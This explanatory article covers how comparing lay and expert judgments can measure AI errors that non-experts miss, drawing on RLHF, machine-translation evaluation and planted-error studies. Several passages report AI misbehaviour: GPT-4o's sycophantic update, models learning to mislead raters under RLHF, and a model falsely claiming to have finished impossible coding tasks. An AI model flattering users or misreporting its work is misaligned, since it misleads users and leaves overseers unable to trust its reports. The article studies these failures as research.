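# Measuring the errors models hide from non-experts by comparing expert and lay judgments

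## What comparing lay and expert judgments can measure

People with no training in medicine, law or programming routinely ask AI systems questions about those subjects, and they do not notice some of the errors in the answers. One way to estimate how often this happens is to have two groups judge the same answers, one with professional training in the subject and one without. An answer that the untrained group accepts and the trained group rejects seems to contain an error that the people most likely to rely on it missed. The careful version of the method counts these answers. A cruder version subtracts the experts' average rating from the untrained group's, which is attractive because it needs only published averages. The two results can differ greatly, even in sign.

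### Why approval is a poor record of errors

The number matters because developers train language models on human approval, and the public ranks them by it. Approval enters training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks into three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Next, they show people alternative answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any text a single score. Finally, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces human raters in this last step because asking people about every answer would cost too much.

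This procedure does not penalize the model for errors that raters miss. If they prefer an answer that contains an error, the error enters the training data as part of a winning answer. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in such data is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown, and that the data can give confidence more weight than accuracy. Models trained too hard against a reward model may then learn to write long, confident-sounding answers that score well but help no more than before. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 paper on using AI to assist human raters, warns that once models exceed people's ability to evaluate them, feedback may reward what merely looks good.

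Developers no longer use RLHF alone at this stage of training. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right. These automatic tests can catch errors that no human rater would spot. The worry about approval therefore applies most to outputs that no program can check, such as advice and explanations.

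Developers seldom publish enough information to judge how reliable their raters are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health chatbots, cites a review of major RLHF papers which found that most report no statistics on how much the raters agreed with one another. Raters who agree can still all miss the same error, but without these statistics readers can't make even a minimal check of reliability.

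Public rankings depend on approval more directly. On the website LMArena, now called Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine a leaderboard. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. LMArena says the votes have changed how developers train their models and which models they release, and it shares some of the data with them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the voters as often untrained and spending perhaps a minute on a judgment, while LMArena says they include subject experts. These descriptions could both be accurate, in which case the leaderboard combines lay and expert judgments that can't be separated using the totals alone.

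In one well-documented case, a developer had both user and expert judgments of a model and followed the wrong ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, for which the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response, then began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The episode can't be used to estimate a rate of persuasive mistakes,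 because the fault was excessive agreeableness rather than factual error, and the company thinks that several changes combined to cause it.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider plans to hand AI safety research over to AI agents. Much of that research consists of tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so a reviewer's approval doesn't establish that the work is correct. Nobody can directly measure errors that even the best reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose using tasks that a specialist can check and a non-specialist cannot, and treating the specialist's verdict as the truth. The non-specialist stands in for future specialists, who may be unable to check the work of models that have surpassed them.

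### Raters and the reference standard

A lay rater, or non-expert, judges an output without training in its subject. Crowd workers are lay raters whom researchers recruit online. An expert rater has professional training in the output's subject. Both terms depend on that subject rather than on general education, so a cardiologist assessing a tenancy agreement is a lay rater.

Training often helps readers notice errors in fine detail. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to assess a model's answers about papers the scientists had written themselves. One question was about the trial runs of a large microphone array before it went into regular use. The model's answer gave a place, a year and the number of faulty microphones. A specialist in language models noted that the answer lacked important detail.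 The scientist noticed this too, but also recognized an error about the order of the tests, because the answer had left out the main early trial, which provided most of the lessons. A reader has to know the project's history to recognize that error.

Expert verdicts are scarce. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a survey of how researchers use human judges to evaluate machine-written text, which found that only 28% of the studies used subject experts. Expert verdicts are also imperfect. The scientists in the later part of the study seemed to catch some errors only after they received a structured list of what to look for.

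The reference standard is whatever a study treats as the truth about an output, such as the verdict of an expert panel, an answer key, a biopsy result or a set of software tests. A study with a biopsy or an answer key can score both lay and expert raters against it. In many studies, however, the expert raters' verdict is itself the reference standard, so the experts are right by definition and the study misses any error that fools both groups. The arithmetic below assumes for now that experts never err.

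### From four outcomes to one average

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and lay raters accept or reject each one. They accept 60 of the wrong answers and reject 90 of the right ones. Every answer falls into one of four cells.

| | Lay raters accept | Lay raters reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Answer is wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

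The answers of interest are the 60 in the lower left cell, which are persuasive but wrong. Several measures use this same table but have different denominators.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | Of the wrong answers, the share that lay raters accept | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| False rejection rate | Of the right answers, the share that lay raters reject | 90 of 900, or 10% |
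| Persuasive-but-wrong share | Of all answers, the share that are both wrong and accepted by lay raters | 60 of 1,000, or 6% |
| Average gap | Lay acceptance rate minus expert acceptance rate | 87% − 90%, or −3 points |
| Paired disagreement | Of all answers, the share that lay raters accept and experts reject, counted answer by answer | 60 of 1,000, or 6% |

The persuasive-but-wrong share equals the error rate times the false acceptance rate, here 10% times 60%, or 6%. The share and the false acceptance rate are worth distinguishing because they can move in opposite directions. A more accurate model might make only 20 errors in 1,000 answers, 18 of which lay raters accept. Its false acceptance rate would be 90%, up from 60%, but its persuasive-but-wrong share would be only 1.8%, down from 6%. The false acceptance rate is more useful for deciding how closely to check an answer already suspected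 of being wrong, while the share is more useful for estimating how many bad answers reach the public unchallenged.

False rejections receive less attention than persuasive errors, but there are good reasons to expect them. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that people who cannot follow a model's answer may rate it very poorly even when it is correct or insightful. Lay raters can also mistake a hedged answer for an evasive one, or reject a true statement because it contradicts a long-held belief. These rejections matter here because they enter the average gap with the opposite sign from persuasive errors.

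The derivation is short. Lay raters accept some right answers and some wrong ones, and experts who never err accept all the right answers and nothing else. Writing "accepted" and "rejected" for the lay verdict, and each term as a share of all answers:

Lay acceptance = (right and accepted) + (wrong and accepted)

Expert acceptance = (right and accepted) + (right and rejected)

Average gap = (wrong and accepted) − (right and rejected)

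The right answers that both groups accept cancel in the subtraction. This leaves the persuasive-but-wrong share minus the share of answers that lay raters wrongly reject, which in the example is 6% minus 9%, or minus 3 points. There are 60 persuasive errors in the example, but a reader who saw only the averages, 87% for lay raters and 90% for experts, might conclude that lay raters were slightly too strict and that such errors were not much of a problem. The paired count includes all 60 because it counts the two kinds of mistake separately.

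Written in terms of rates, with *e* for the error rate, the identity becomes:

Average gap = *e* × (false acceptance rate) − (1 − *e*) × (false rejection rate)

This form shows that the more accurate the model, the less false rejection it takes to hide a high rate of false acceptance. With an error rate of 10%, right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so each percentage point of false rejection offsets nine points of false acceptance. Lay raters who accept 60% of the errors will therefore show an average gap of zero if they also reject about 6.7% of the right answers.

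The averages limit the answer only loosely. Because the number of wrong rejections cannot fall below zero, a positive gap sets a minimum for persuasive errors. If lay acceptance were five points above expert acceptance, at least 5% of all answers would be persuasive and wrong. A negative gap sets no useful minimum. In the example, averages of 87% and 90% fit a table with no persuasive errors and 30 wrong rejections, but they fit just as well with a table in which lay raters accept all 100 errors and reject 130 right answers.

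Changes in the gap are no safer to interpret than its level. Suppose the developer makes the model's explanations clearer, so that lay raters now reject 45 right answers instead of 90, while still accepting the same 60 wrong ones. Lay acceptance rises from 87% to 91.5%, and the gap moves from minus 3 points to plus 1.5, because lay raters have become better at recognizing right answers. Someone who used the gap to measure deception would wrongly conclude that the model had become more misleading.

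Studies that report mean ratings instead of acceptance rates are harder to interpret. If lay raters give a set of answers 4.1 out of 5 on average and experts give it 3.9, the lay raters may have been persuaded by errors, but they may also just score more generously, or score friendliness while the experts score accuracy. The identity above requires verdicts of right or wrong, which mean ratings don't provide. Votes between two answers are even harder to use, because a person can prefer the better of two wrong answers without believing either.

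The paired count avoids the cancellation, but it requires both groups to judge the same outputs and the researchers to release each verdict with its output rather than only the totals. The same records also give the reverse count, the number of answers that experts accept and lay raters reject. In the example that number is 90, and subtracting it from 60 recovers the average gap of minus 30 answers in 1,000.

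### What it means for a model to hide an error

The fact that lay raters approved 60 wrong answers does not explain why they approved them. The phrase "errors that models hide" suggests that the model caused the approval, but the count is not evidence of that. The word "hide" does not distinguish between errors the rater did not notice, errors made convincing by their presentation, and errors the model was trained or meant to conceal.

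A lay reader can miss a model's error even when the model does nothing to hide it. The answer about the microphone array is plausibly an example. Nothing in its wording seems designed to mislead, but a reader who didn't know the project's history could not have seen what was wrong with the sequence of tests. A lay reader would miss a misprint in a table of drug doses for the same reason. Such readers lack the knowledge to spot the error, so they would miss it even if the answer were as plain as possible.

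Presentation is a separate cause, because readers can be more or less likely to accept the same false claim depending on how it is presented. *Search Arena* (2025) collected more than 24,000 paired conversations between users and models that could search the web, and found that the number of citations in an answer influenced users' preferences even when the cited material did not directly support the claim. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating model answers were strongly influenced by fluent, natural language rather than by factual accuracy. It treats an error as the joint product of a plausible answer and a reader's shortcuts, which is a reason not to separate the two too sharply. A fluent answer may simply discourage the checking that would have exposed the mistake, without persuading readers of anything in particular.

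Researchers can isolate the effect of presentation by holding the claim fixed and changing how people encounter it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did this with questions about science, logic and probability, each offering two possible answers. Undergraduates in a preliminary test averaged 47% on the questions, slightly worse than guessing. Participants first answered on their own, then received advice on five of the questions and could revise their answers. In one of the four experiments, some participants discussed the question with an AI assistant, while others saw only a line stating the assistant's answer. The conversations were substantially more persuasive. Both groups received the same kind of recommendation, so the difference must come from the conversation, but this comparison does not separate the effect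 of the assistant's reasons from the effect of its conversational style.

The same experiments suggest that lay judgment offers little protection against wrong advice on questions of this kind. When participants never learned whether the advice had been right, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and a model that was always right 38% of the time. Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive and do not conclude that falsehood has an advantage. Even equal persuasiveness is troubling, because raters who approve answers during training or on a public website often don't learn whether those answers were right either.

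To test the effect of presentation on the 1,000 answers, researchers could randomly assign a second group of lay raters to see the same 100 wrong answers in plain prose, without citations or assurances. Suppose this group accepts 35 of them instead of 60. Presentation then accounts for a net 25 acceptances, and 35 errors get through even without it. The researchers would need to rewrite the 900 right answers as well. If raters also rejected many more of those in the plain style, then the original style had made raters more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike.

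Saying that a model conceals its errors is a stronger claim, and evidence about raters alone cannot support it. The intent is known in the experiments by Jones and colleagues because the researchers instructed the models to argue for false answers. An outsider does not know the intent behind an ordinary commercial model's answers. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish misleading behavior that researchers induce on purpose from misleading behavior that emerges under standard training.

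Training can favor concealed errors even when neither the developer nor the model intends it. Bowkis and colleagues, who set deliberate sabotage aside, describe the mechanism as selection. Reviewers mark down the errors they catch, so training makes those errors rarer. The errors they miss are not penalized, so they make up a growing share of those that remain. In the example, suppose training eliminates 20 of the 40 errors that lay raters had been catching and changes nothing else. The model now makes 80 errors instead of 100, and lay raters still accept 60 of them. The false acceptance rate has risen from 60% to 75%, although no error has become more convincing and the persuasive-but-wrong share is still 6%.

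A rise in the false acceptance rate after training can therefore mean that the model has learned to argue better for wrong answers, or merely that it has stopped making obvious mistakes. To tell which, researchers have to compare errors of the same kind from before and after training, and know what the training rewarded. Bowkis and colleagues, for example, cite a test on impossible coding tasks in which GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, falsely reported having completed the work in 29% of samples. These reports were clearly false, since the tasks were impossible, but researchers would need the training record to tell whether earlier training had rewarded such reports because reviewers believed them.

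## Machine translation: crowd workers and professional translators

Machine translation provides the earliest well-documented case in which changing the raters helped overturn a headline result. The disputed systems date from 2017 to 2020, and newer language models now lead the field. The case is still worth studying because lay raters and professional translators repeatedly judged the same translations, and the researchers released their data. The systems also learned mainly from existing translations rather than from raters' approval, so their training had not favored errors that raters miss.

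### The claim of human parity

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. They defined parity as no significant difference between raters' scores for the machine's translations and for human translations. The raters were bilingual crowd workers, who scored sentences from 0 to 100 in random order, without seeing the surrounding article. Toral, Castilho and colleagues point out in *Attaining the Unattainable* (2018) that Microsoft gave no details of how it chose these workers or how well they knew the two languages.

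A finding of no difference depends heavily on the raters. Raters who scored at random would find parity between any two translations, because the average scores would differ only by chance.

Toral and colleagues ran a new comparison on 49 articles from the same test set. Two of their five raters were professional Chinese-to-English translators. The other three were bilingual researchers in language technology with no translation qualifications, so they count as lay raters here, although they were not crowd workers. For each sentence, the raters saw the Chinese text with its neighboring sentences and ranked the English translations by a human, the Microsoft system and Google Translate, with ties allowed. The rankings yielded 6,675 pairwise judgments.

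To turn these judgments into scores, Toral and colleagues used TrueSkill, a method originally developed for ranking players of online games. It treats each judgment as a match between two translations and estimates a skill score for each source of translations. The further apart two scores are, the more reliably the higher one should win. The scores have no natural unit, so only the differences between them matter. These are the results for the 41 articles that were originally in Chinese:

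| | Professional translators | Lay raters |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 2.247 | 1.324 |
| Microsoft system | 1.197 | 0.940 |
| Google Translate | −3.461 | −2.268 |
| Human minus Microsoft | 1.050 | 0.384 |
| Number of judgments | 1,785 | 2,088 |

Both groups ranked the human translation first, but only the professionals' preference for it over the Microsoft system was statistically significant. The lay raters supplied more judgments, so a shortage of data does not explain the difference. They could recognize large differences in quality, since they placed Google Translate far below the other two, but they had trouble with the closer comparison between the human translation and the Microsoft system, on which the parity claim depended.

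The professionals also agreed with each other more often. On the 18 articles that all five raters completed, kappa was 0.254 between the professionals and 0.130 among the lay raters. On all 49 articles, which only two of the lay raters finished, the figures were 0.265 and 0.196. Even the professionals' agreement was low. If two raters would agree on a third of judgments by chance, a kappa of 0.254 means they agreed on about half.

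Five people are too few to establish how professionals and lay raters differ in general. The groups also differed in native language as well as training. One of the professionals was a native English speaker, while all three lay raters were native Chinese speakers, and a native English speaker may notice clumsy English more easily.

### Original language and context

Besides changing the raters, Toral and colleagues separated the results by the language in which each sentence was originally written. About half of the 2,001 sentences in Microsoft's test set were originally in English. Human translators had put them into Chinese, and the systems translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. With all five raters combined, the human translation beat the Microsoft system by 1.939 to 1.199 on text originally in Chinese.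 On text originally in English, the system scored higher, 1.059 to 0.772, but the difference was not significant.

This factor alone undermined the parity claim. When Toral and colleagues reanalyzed Microsoft's own crowd ratings and kept only the texts originally written in Chinese, the human translations scored significantly higher than the machine translations. The crowd workers had detected a difference, but the easier half of the test set had hidden it, so the episode is weaker evidence against lay raters than it first appears.

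Context also affected professionals' judgments. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) asked professional translators which of two versions, one human and one by the Microsoft system, better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. The translators had no significant preference when shown isolated sentences, choosing the machine's version 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%. When shown whole articles, they had a significant preference for the human version, choosing it 52% of the time and the machine's 37%.

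In one article in the test set, the system called a Hong Kong festival the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone who reads only the second sentence in English has little reason to object to it. Professional training does not help much with an error the rater cannot see, so expert judgments are a poor reference standard if the experts have seen too little of the text.

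Neither factor can explain the difference between the two groups in the table, because both ranked the same sentences with the same context. This comparison is the part of the re-evaluation that is relevant to expertise.

### What lay raters let pass

Sheila Castilho, who co-wrote both re-evaluations, had already compared crowd workers with professional translators in 2017. That work covered 11 languages, and according to Läubli and colleagues' summary, the crowd workers scored machine translations higher for both fluency and accuracy and changed very little when asked to correct them. Castilho and her co-authors suggested that people without training miss subtle faults and tend to accept a translation that is hard to fix. The second habit complicates any count of missed errors, because a worker who sees a problem and leaves it alone produces the same record as one who sees nothing.

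Lay raters' leniency can also favor human translations. In one item from the study by Toral and colleagues, about an event at a Los Angeles library, the human translation omitted the words "downtown" and "history" and read awkwardly. Both professionals ranked it below the Microsoft system's translation, but two of the three lay raters ranked the translations as equal. Toral and colleagues present this as a sign that lay raters are too tolerant of machine errors, but the errors that decided the professionals' ranking were in the human translation.

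Even if lay raters have the same false acceptance rate for machine and human translations, they help whichever has more flawed sentences, because more of its errors go unnoticed. One of Läubli's co-authors checked 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them, and found at least one error in 118 of the machine translations and 81 of the human ones. If lay raters overlooked half of the flawed sentences on each side, they would notice 59 flawed machine translations and about 40 flawed human ones. The difference would shrink from 37 sentences to about 19, which favors the machine.

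### Marking errors instead of giving scores

The largest comparison from this period came from Google. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used translations from the 2020 edition of an annual contest between systems run by WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. Professional translators assessed ten sets of translations, some of them human, in each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English.

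The professionals used a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A rater sees the whole document and highlights each error in a segment, which is usually one or a few sentences. The rater then gives each error a severity and a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology. A major error may mislead the reader or significantly change the meaning, while a minor one is noticeable but less harmful. In Google's version, a major error adds 5 points to the score, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment with one mistranslated word, one awkward phrase and one misplaced comma would score 6.1. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, or give 25 points to a segment too garbled to analyze. The final score is the average over three raters, and lower is better.

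The new rankings differed sharply from WMT's. In Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of the nine they scored. Under MQM it came second of ten, behind the other human translation. The two human translations scored 3.62 and 3.43, where lower is better, and the best machine translation scored 5.03. In English to German, WMT's ranking relied on a mixture of researchers and translators, and three human translations had come first, fourth and tenth. Under MQM they came first, second and third.

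This can't all be credited to expertise, because the task changed along with the raters. The professionals marked errors, while WMT's raters gave overall scores. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers also compared each translation with a human-written English version instead of the Chinese original.

Freitag and colleagues collected further ratings that help separate the effect of the raters' expertise from that of the error-marking task. They asked crowd workers and a different group of professionals to score each segment from 0 to 6 with the document available. The professionals' simple scores ranked the systems in nearly the same order as MQM did, so the error-marking task explains little of the change in the rankings. The task mattered more for single segments, on which the two methods agreed only moderately.

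Some of the results for English to German appear below, with the average gap added.

| Translation | Crowd workers (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Average gap | MQM score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Human P | 5.04 | 4.32 | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku, the best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 | 2.02 |
| Online-A, the weakest machine | 4.85 | 3.32 | 1.53 | 2.99 |

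The gap between the crowd workers' and the professionals' average scores widens steadily as the MQM score worsens, mostly because the professionals' scores vary more. The crowd workers' averages span 0.46 points, against 1.84 for the professionals, so the gap is close to a constant minus the professionals' score. Ranking the translations by the gap is therefore much the same as ranking them by the professionals' scores alone, and the crowd workers' averages add little to an estimate of hidden errors.

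This pattern does not hold for Chinese to English. The weakest system by MQM had more errors than the strongest (5.85 against 5.03) but a smaller average gap (0.94 against 1.01), because the crowd workers had noticed some of its faults and marked it down. A poor system can therefore have a small gap if its errors are obvious.

Crowd workers erred in the other direction on Human P, a translation that linguists produced by rewording an existing one as freely as they could. They ranked it below the best machine translations, while the professionals ranked it above all of them, so the crowd workers' error resembles false rejection. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

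### Missed errors or noisy judgment

Scores that bunch together could mean that lay raters overlook errors, or that they judge erratically. Erratic judgment can shrink the human translation's lead even if raters are not lenient toward the machine. Suppose that professionals, leaving ties aside, prefer the human translation in 60% of comparisons, and that lay raters agree with them in half of the comparisons and pick at random in the rest. Lay raters will then prefer the human translation in 55% of comparisons, which reduces its lead from 20 percentage points to 10. Detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many comparisons, so a real difference can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

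This explanation would account for the lower kappa among lay raters in the study by Toral and colleagues, but so would missed errors. A rater who cannot see the error that distinguishes two translations has to guess or declare a tie, and two raters who guess will often disagree.

Scores on a fixed scale seem more informative, because random scoring should pull averages toward the middle while leniency should push them toward the top. Google's crowd workers gave scores near the top. They almost matched the professionals on the best German translation and were far more generous to the worst, and their average scores covered a quarter of the professionals' range. Two explanations fit these averages equally well. Crowd workers may have missed errors, noticing only about a quarter of the faults for which professionals deducted points. Or a quarter of their scores may have been careful, while the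 rest averaged about 5.4 whatever the translation, because inattentive workers habitually clicked near the top of the scale. Ratings of individual segments could help decide between these explanations, since inattentive workers would give high scores even to garbled text.

Neither explanation accounts for a reversed preference, since random choices can only shrink a lead. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) found such a reversal in German-to-English translations from the 2019 campaign. Two professionals preferred one of the human versions to the machine's, by 46% to 34% and by 57% to 35%, while the only lay rater preferred the machine's by 66% to 19%. A single rater is weak evidence, however, and in English-to-Russian translations both lay raters and professionals significantly preferred the human version, with kappas of 0.238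 and 0.239.

Recent work suggests that time and care account for much of what looks like expertise. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 WMT campaign. WMT's annotators had used Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler method related to MQM in which raters mark errors as major or minor and then give a score from 0 to 100. Popov and colleagues gave nearly the same task to in-house evaluators, native Russian speakers with advanced English who did not need a translation degree or experience, and gave a more detailed scheme to professional translators.

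| | WMT's annotators | In-house evaluators | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |

The in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as WMT's annotators and almost as many major errors as the professionals. Comparing only WMT's annotators with the professionals would have made the whole difference look like an effect of professional training. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have the same people try every scheme, so the differences between the last two columns could come from the task as well as the raters.

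Two groups can also mark similar numbers of errors but disagree about which passages are wrong. The in-house evaluators found only 52% of the errors that the professionals marked, and the professionals found only 65% of those that the in-house evaluators marked. Some of the marks that only the in-house evaluators made may be matters of taste, but if any are real errors, the professionals missed them, and their judgments are an incomplete reference standard.

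### How WMT chooses raters now

By 2025, WMT had largely moved away from ordinary crowd workers. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the raters as professional annotators, but their backgrounds varied widely. Professional translators or linguists judged translations into Chinese and Japanese. For Icelandic, the raters were translators with 3 to 25 years of experience. A university's linguists, researchers and students judged the pairs involving Czech. For Italian, the AI company Cohere used bilingual employees experienced in assessing language model outputs. Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, supplied bilingual workers with good records on its platform for six languages, including Russian and Ukrainian. Most raters used ESA, and those for two language pairs used MQM.

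Professional raters' scores correlated only weakly with each other, at 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese. Among Toloka's workers, the correlation ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. The languages and the number of raters also differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the groups.

Human translations shared or held first place in only 6 of 15 language pairs. In Icelandic, the human translation scored 20 points higher than the best machine translation on a 100-point scale, while in Russian it fell into the third tier. The difference may partly reflect the raters, who were experienced translators for Icelandic and platform workers for Russian. But the Russian human translation may also have been weak, since two automatic evaluators gave it a lower average score than the human translation in any other pair they assessed.

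Automatic evaluation may make the choice of raters less important. Freitag and colleagues had already found that some automatic metrics matched the professionals' rankings better than WMT's human ratings did. *Beyond Prompts*, a 2026 study of evaluators built on language models, reports that one such evaluator detects errors as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. But developers can optimize for such metrics. In the 2025 campaign, one system came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human raters ranked it considerably lower.

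For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system, except obviously broken ones, using a contrastive version of ESA that shows raters the document. The plan did not specify the raters' qualifications. WMT also planned to have no human translations for many language pairs, and encouraged translators working on the rest to start from machine output. This would leave fewer independent human translations for testing claims of parity.

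## Answers with planted errors, and tasks where expertise made no difference

Most of the translation studies treated the professionals' judgments as correct, so they could not measure how many errors the professionals missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. They take answers they know to be right, insert mistakes into some of them and ask raters to judge the whole set. Because they know where every mistake is, they can score lay and expert raters against the same reference standard and calculate each group's false acceptance and false rejection rates.

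Planting errors doesn't directly measure the share of answers that are persuasive but wrong, because that share depends on how often the model errs. In this design, the researchers choose how many answers are wrong. If raters accept 60% of planted errors and half of the answers contain one, the share in the test is 30%. For a model that errs in 10% of its answers, the share would be 6%, assuming raters miss the model's own errors as often as planted ones.

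### Factual errors, grammar and length

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in answers to find out which faults reduced approval the most. They chose 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, and left out mathematics, coding and other subjects that call for expertise. GPT-4, then a leading model, wrote 12 versions of the answer to each question, made up of six kinds of answer in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. One kind was correct, one contained a single minor factual error, one about three minor errors and one about three major ones. The other two were factually correct but imitated learners of English, one with spelling mistakes and one with broken grammar.

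Wu and Aji checked every answer by hand because GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors they had asked for. The minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. The major ones were false facts or bad advice, and some were obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Raters compared two answers to the same question and picked the better one or declared a tie. All 5,280 pairs were judged by 377 crowd workers in the United States with excellent records on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website. Another 20 raters, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but did not specialize in the subjects of the questions, so both groups count as lay raters here. The 20 raters spent about two minutes on each comparison,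 while the crowd workers only had to wait 20 seconds before submitting.

Wu and Aji converted these choices into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. Every kind of answer starts with 1,000 points. Before each comparison between answers A and B, their current ratings *R* give an expected score for A:

Expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each comparison, an answer's rating changes by 32 times the difference between its actual and expected scores. If both answers are rated 1,000, each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner gains 16 points and the loser loses 16. The order of the comparisons affects the ratings, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders.

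Raters judged the overall quality of the answers and, in a separate exercise, their accuracy, helpfulness and language. The table shows two of the comparisons, with the expected scores added.

| | Crowd workers | Raters with master's degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: short correct answers | 963 | 1,040 |
| Accuracy: short answers with several major errors | 955 | 787 |
| Expected score of the correct answer | 0.51 | 0.81 |
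| Overall: short correct answers | 970 | 1,029 |
| Overall: long answers with several major errors | 1,025 | 892 |
| Expected score of the correct answer | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The crowd workers judged short answers with several major errors and short correct answers to be almost equally accurate. They preferred long answers full of major errors to short correct ones when judging overall quality.

A rater can notice a flaw in an answer and still prefer that answer overall. Wu and Aji also used GPT-4 as a judge, and it sometimes chose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one even after pointing out the errors. A person who values detail could do the same. The accuracy ratings are better evidence of whether raters missed the errors, because length should not count toward accuracy.

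Inattention probably explains part of the near-tie on accuracy. Random clicking pulls every Elo rating toward 1,000, and the crowd workers were indecisive even about faults that take no knowledge to spot. When they judged language alone, their ratings implied an expected score of only 0.56 for a long correct answer against one in broken English. The other group's figures rest on few direct comparisons. Its 200 judgments were spread over 66 possible pairings of twelve kinds of answer, or about three for each pairing, so most of the evidence for the difference between 1,040 and 787 comes from comparisons with other kinds of answer.

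### Checking summaries against a source

In a second test, raters had the text they needed to find the errors. For *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) screened applicants for a job checking summaries of science fiction stories. The stories were about 5,200 words long on average. Applicants saw clauses from summaries and judged whether the story supported each one. The researchers had falsified half of the clauses by negating them or swapping a name or other detail, and had checked by hand that the story no longer supported them.

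Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "Master's qualification" got 62% right (kappa 0.15), while freelancers with professional writing experience got 90% right (kappa 0.71). Half of the clauses were false, so accuracy is 100% minus the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. The two rates therefore add up to 76 percentage points for the crowd workers and 20 for the freelancers. Accuracy alone can't distinguish credulous raters from careless ones, because the crowd workers could have accepted 76% of the false clauses and rejected no true ones, or made each kind of mistake 38% of the time.

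The freelancers' advantage can't come from specialist knowledge, since everyone had the story. Time, care and reading skill are more likely explanations, as they are for the in-house translation evaluators who marked almost as many major errors as professionals. When Krishna and colleagues later highlighted the relevant passages for their freelancers, accuracy stayed about the same, at 92% with highlights and 93% without. Most of the freelancers they questioned said they had to read the whole story anyway.

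### Planted errors in newer studies

Both tests used text from 2023 or earlier, and models have improved a lot since. More recent studies put planted errors into settings closer to ordinary use. *Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots*, from 2025, examined people learning science and mathematics online with a chatbot that made factual errors. According to Stevens News, the learners also had a textbook and search engines, a button under each response for reporting problems, and a small bonus for using it. They still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. They may have noticed some errors without reporting them, so they missed at most about 85%. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, a 2026 follow-up by the same group (Li, Song and colleagues), cites earlier findings that learners miss errors because they trust the chatbot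 too much, have too much to take in, or put short-term gains first.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* mentions a similar figure from a 2026 Wharton business school study, in which people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time.

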